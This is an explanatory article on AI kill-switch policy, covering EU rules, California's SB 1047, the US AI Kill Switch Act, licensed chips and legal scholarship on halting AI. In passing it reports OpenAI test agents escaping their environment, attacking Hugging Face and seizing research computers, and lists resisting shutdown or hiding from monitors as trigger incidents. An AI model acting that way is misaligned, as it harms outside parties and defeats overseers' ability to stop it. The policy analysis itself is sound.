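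These duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Even then, whether Article 14 applies will depend on how people use a system, not how capable it is. It would probably not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing them.

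### California's veto

California came close to requiring an off switch for the most capable AI models. Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have needed to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting training and every copy of the model under their control. Each developer would have decided when to do this, following its own written safety plan, and outside auditors would have checked each year that it was complying with the law.

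Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that it could give the public a false sense of security because it applied only to the largest models, while smaller ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, makes developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents but does not require an off switch.

Newsom returned to the idea on 18 September 2026, when he ordered a panel of experts to draft an AI safety guide and consider a kill switch, or emergency off switch, according to The Indian Express. The order does not require any company to build one.

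### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, a House bill that Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them the year before. The company would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down completely.

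The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but only once a "covered incident" had occurred. Unintended behaviour that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage would count. So would some behaviour that harms nobody, such as interfering with a lawful instruction to shut down, hiding from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that the developer did not intend. The last of these is so broad that it might cover a chatbot that learned to flatter users for higher ratings, so a lot would depend on the Secretary's judgement and on the requirement that orders be proportionate.

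After an order, officials would use audits or inspections to check that the company had obeyed. But the bill doesn't require companies to test their off switches before an emergency, which is a serious omission. According to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, the software company Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79 per cent of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Most of these organisations probably used AI rather than developed it, but a developer's untested switch could fail too.

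A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, and the Attorney General could also take it to court. The fine would ruin a small firm, but a company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and might decide to pay.

The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) therefore asks whether it would cover an incident like the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test of an unreleased model. The bill might cover such an attack, because it defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI's agents had left theirs. But OpenAI could argue that the test was still going on, or that the bill does not cover a model it had not offered to anyone. Lawmakers could rule out the first argument by ending the exemption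 as soon as a system affects outsiders.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027, after which someone would have to introduce it again.

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Officials could use this power before an incident, when the Kill Switch Act would not yet allow an order.

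### The blocked Senate bill and the White House

On 16 September 2026, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass the AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks of superintelligence, but Kennedy rejected the proposal as a further delay. Tom Kean Jr, a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill of the same name eight days later.

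Kennedy's bill would have required developers of advanced models to install an off switch but let them decide when to use it. The requirement would help a company that wanted to stop its system but otherwise couldn't, though not one that could stop its system but had more to gain by leaving it on.

President Donald Trump opposes new regulation of AI. On 14 September he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and suggested that strict rules would bankrupt the industry. Axios reported that he has also said people will "always have something to stop them", which he described as "a little gear". Sceptics likewise claim that AI can be switched off, but no federal law requires anyone to build an off switch.

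Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that Trump had threatened to become "Mr. Veto" if that happened. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require many Republican votes. The Kill Switch Act does have a Republican sponsor.

Some critics of kill switches still want regulation. Giella reports that Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, would rather require monitoring, because he thinks AI systems cannot yet "autonomously grab computers" and become impossible to stop. He is right that people can still shut them down, although OpenAI's agents seized some of the company's research computers in July. But monitoring does little good unless someone can act on the warnings, and it is safer to build the switch before anyone needs it.

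### Chips that need a licence

The German broadcaster DW points out that the Kill Switch Act would still depend on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) proposed licensed chips, which would put the switch in the hardware instead. The authority that issued the licences could stop a system by refusing to renew them, without having to find the chips or persuade their owner.

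Digital signatures are one way to do this. Each licence would name one chip and an expiry date, and the issuer would sign it with a secret key. The chip would check the signature before running. If licences lasted 30 days and expired on evenly spread dates, half of a rogue system's chips would stop within 15 days of the issuer's decision to stop renewing them, and the rest within 30. One-day licences would stop them all within a day, but a fault at the issuer could halt every hospital and bank that relied on such chips.

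Making the chips resist tampering, as CNAS says they must, is difficult because the owner has the chip in hand and can attack it for months. Designers would have to guard against several kinds of tampering:

- The owner might install software that skips the licence check. The chip should run only software that its maker has signed, and refuse old versions with known flaws.
- The owner might turn back the clock so that the licence never expires. A licence could instead allow a fixed number of calculations.
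- The owner might open the chip and disable the check. Physical shielding would make this harder, and giving each chip its own key would keep one broken chip from unlocking the others.
- A thief might steal the issuer's signing key. The issuer could divide it among several people, so that no one person could sign a licence alone.

Such changes could take years, The Indian Express reports, because chip makers would have to avoid slowing the chips down.

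### The law of ordering a halt

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, argues that a law on stopping something has to settle what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts. The simplest case is the red button beside an escalator, because the danger is easy to see and anyone may press the button. Yet in February 2026, when a man's clothing caught in an escalator at a station near Boston, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later.

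AI systems are much harder cases, as Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 showed. Anthropic could cut off access, but the government did not publish its order or the legal basis for it. Officials cited a way to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe AI, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Access returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter to block the bypass.

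Perez surveyed 40 sets of rules on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping an AI system. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when a system could restart. South Korea's law, for example, provides for an "emergency shutdown" of some services, but only when a government agency requests it. The Kill Switch Act would fill some of these gaps by naming who gives the order and requiring the company to preserve the model's parameters and records, but it sets no conditions for restarting a system.

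Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle, people mostly lacked the legal authority to stop the system in cases such as deepfakes and fraud, and the technical means in cases involving agents and physical machines. These results are rough, because language models can misread a case and reports may not mention a stop. They suggest that requiring off switches would help most with agents and robots, and that clearer legal powers would help more with deepfakes and fraud.

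### Misuse and false confidence

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the government was far more likely to misuse the bill or cause unexpected problems with it than to stop an emergency. For example, a government could use a safety order to punish a company it disliked.

The bill has some protections against this. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that officials would not hold a switch or have direct access to companies' computers. They would also have to report each order to Congress, and the company could ask a federal appeals court to review it. But these protections might come too late, because the order would stay in force while the company took up to 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and the Secretary took up to five more days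 to answer. Even so, Anthropic had no such procedure in June, and its models were not fully back for 19 days.

A hacker might also seize an off switch and use it to shut down a service that people need. Companies can already cut off their own services, so a duty to keep that ability adds little risk. Licensed chips would add much more risk, because anyone who took over the licensing system could stop all the chips.

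Thierer also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to do better. This can happen, but the current baseline is very low. Perez finds that no leading developer's safety framework commits to designing models that can be stopped, or provides for halting a model that is already running.

Reason also reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to the Hugging Face attack, but the bill's published draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

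### Sudden halts and published models

Shutting down an AI system suddenly can harm people who depend on it. Darren Guccione, the head of Keeper Security, told ITPro that smaller companies may suffer most, because many of them are likely to rely on the same few models. The Kill Switch Act would partly address this by requiring the Secretary, when writing the detailed rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and milder steps than a shutdown, such as slowing a system down, disabling one ability or moving users to an earlier version. An earlier version won't help if it has the same flaw, so businesses also need a fallback. Guccione advises them to list which of their essential processes rely on AI and who supplies it.

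A developer cannot shut down the copies of an open-weight model that other people run, so SB 1047 covered only copies under the developer's control. The Kill Switch Act would cover a company that sold access to an open-weight model, but only if the company earned enough from it. Someone running a private copy would be exempt.

In an interview summarised in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu answers that advanced models whose parameters are not public are already hacking other companies. That is a good reason to begin with those models, but it will be a weaker defence of the bill if open-weight models become as capable as the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Licensed chips could stop private copies too, but only those running on the new chips.

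### Who is responsible

Perez objects to the phrase "kill switch" because it makes stopping an AI sound like an engineering problem. The phrase leaves out who is responsible if a stop fails, comes too late or turns out to be a mistake. An agent may depend on a developer's model, a cloud company's computers and a customer's software, and each company could expect another to act. One could reply that a blunt phrase helps voters and lawmakers understand the aim, and is acceptable as long as the law itself assigns the duties.

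The Kill Switch Act makes the company responsible for obeying a shutdown order, but does not say who would compensate customers if the order was a mistake. Perez would require an off switch at every point where an agent can be halted, and give the government emergency power over the infrastructure that agents run on. He would also give regulators and independent evaluators a right to see the evidence needed to decide whether to stop an agent, and add backup measures in case the stop fails.
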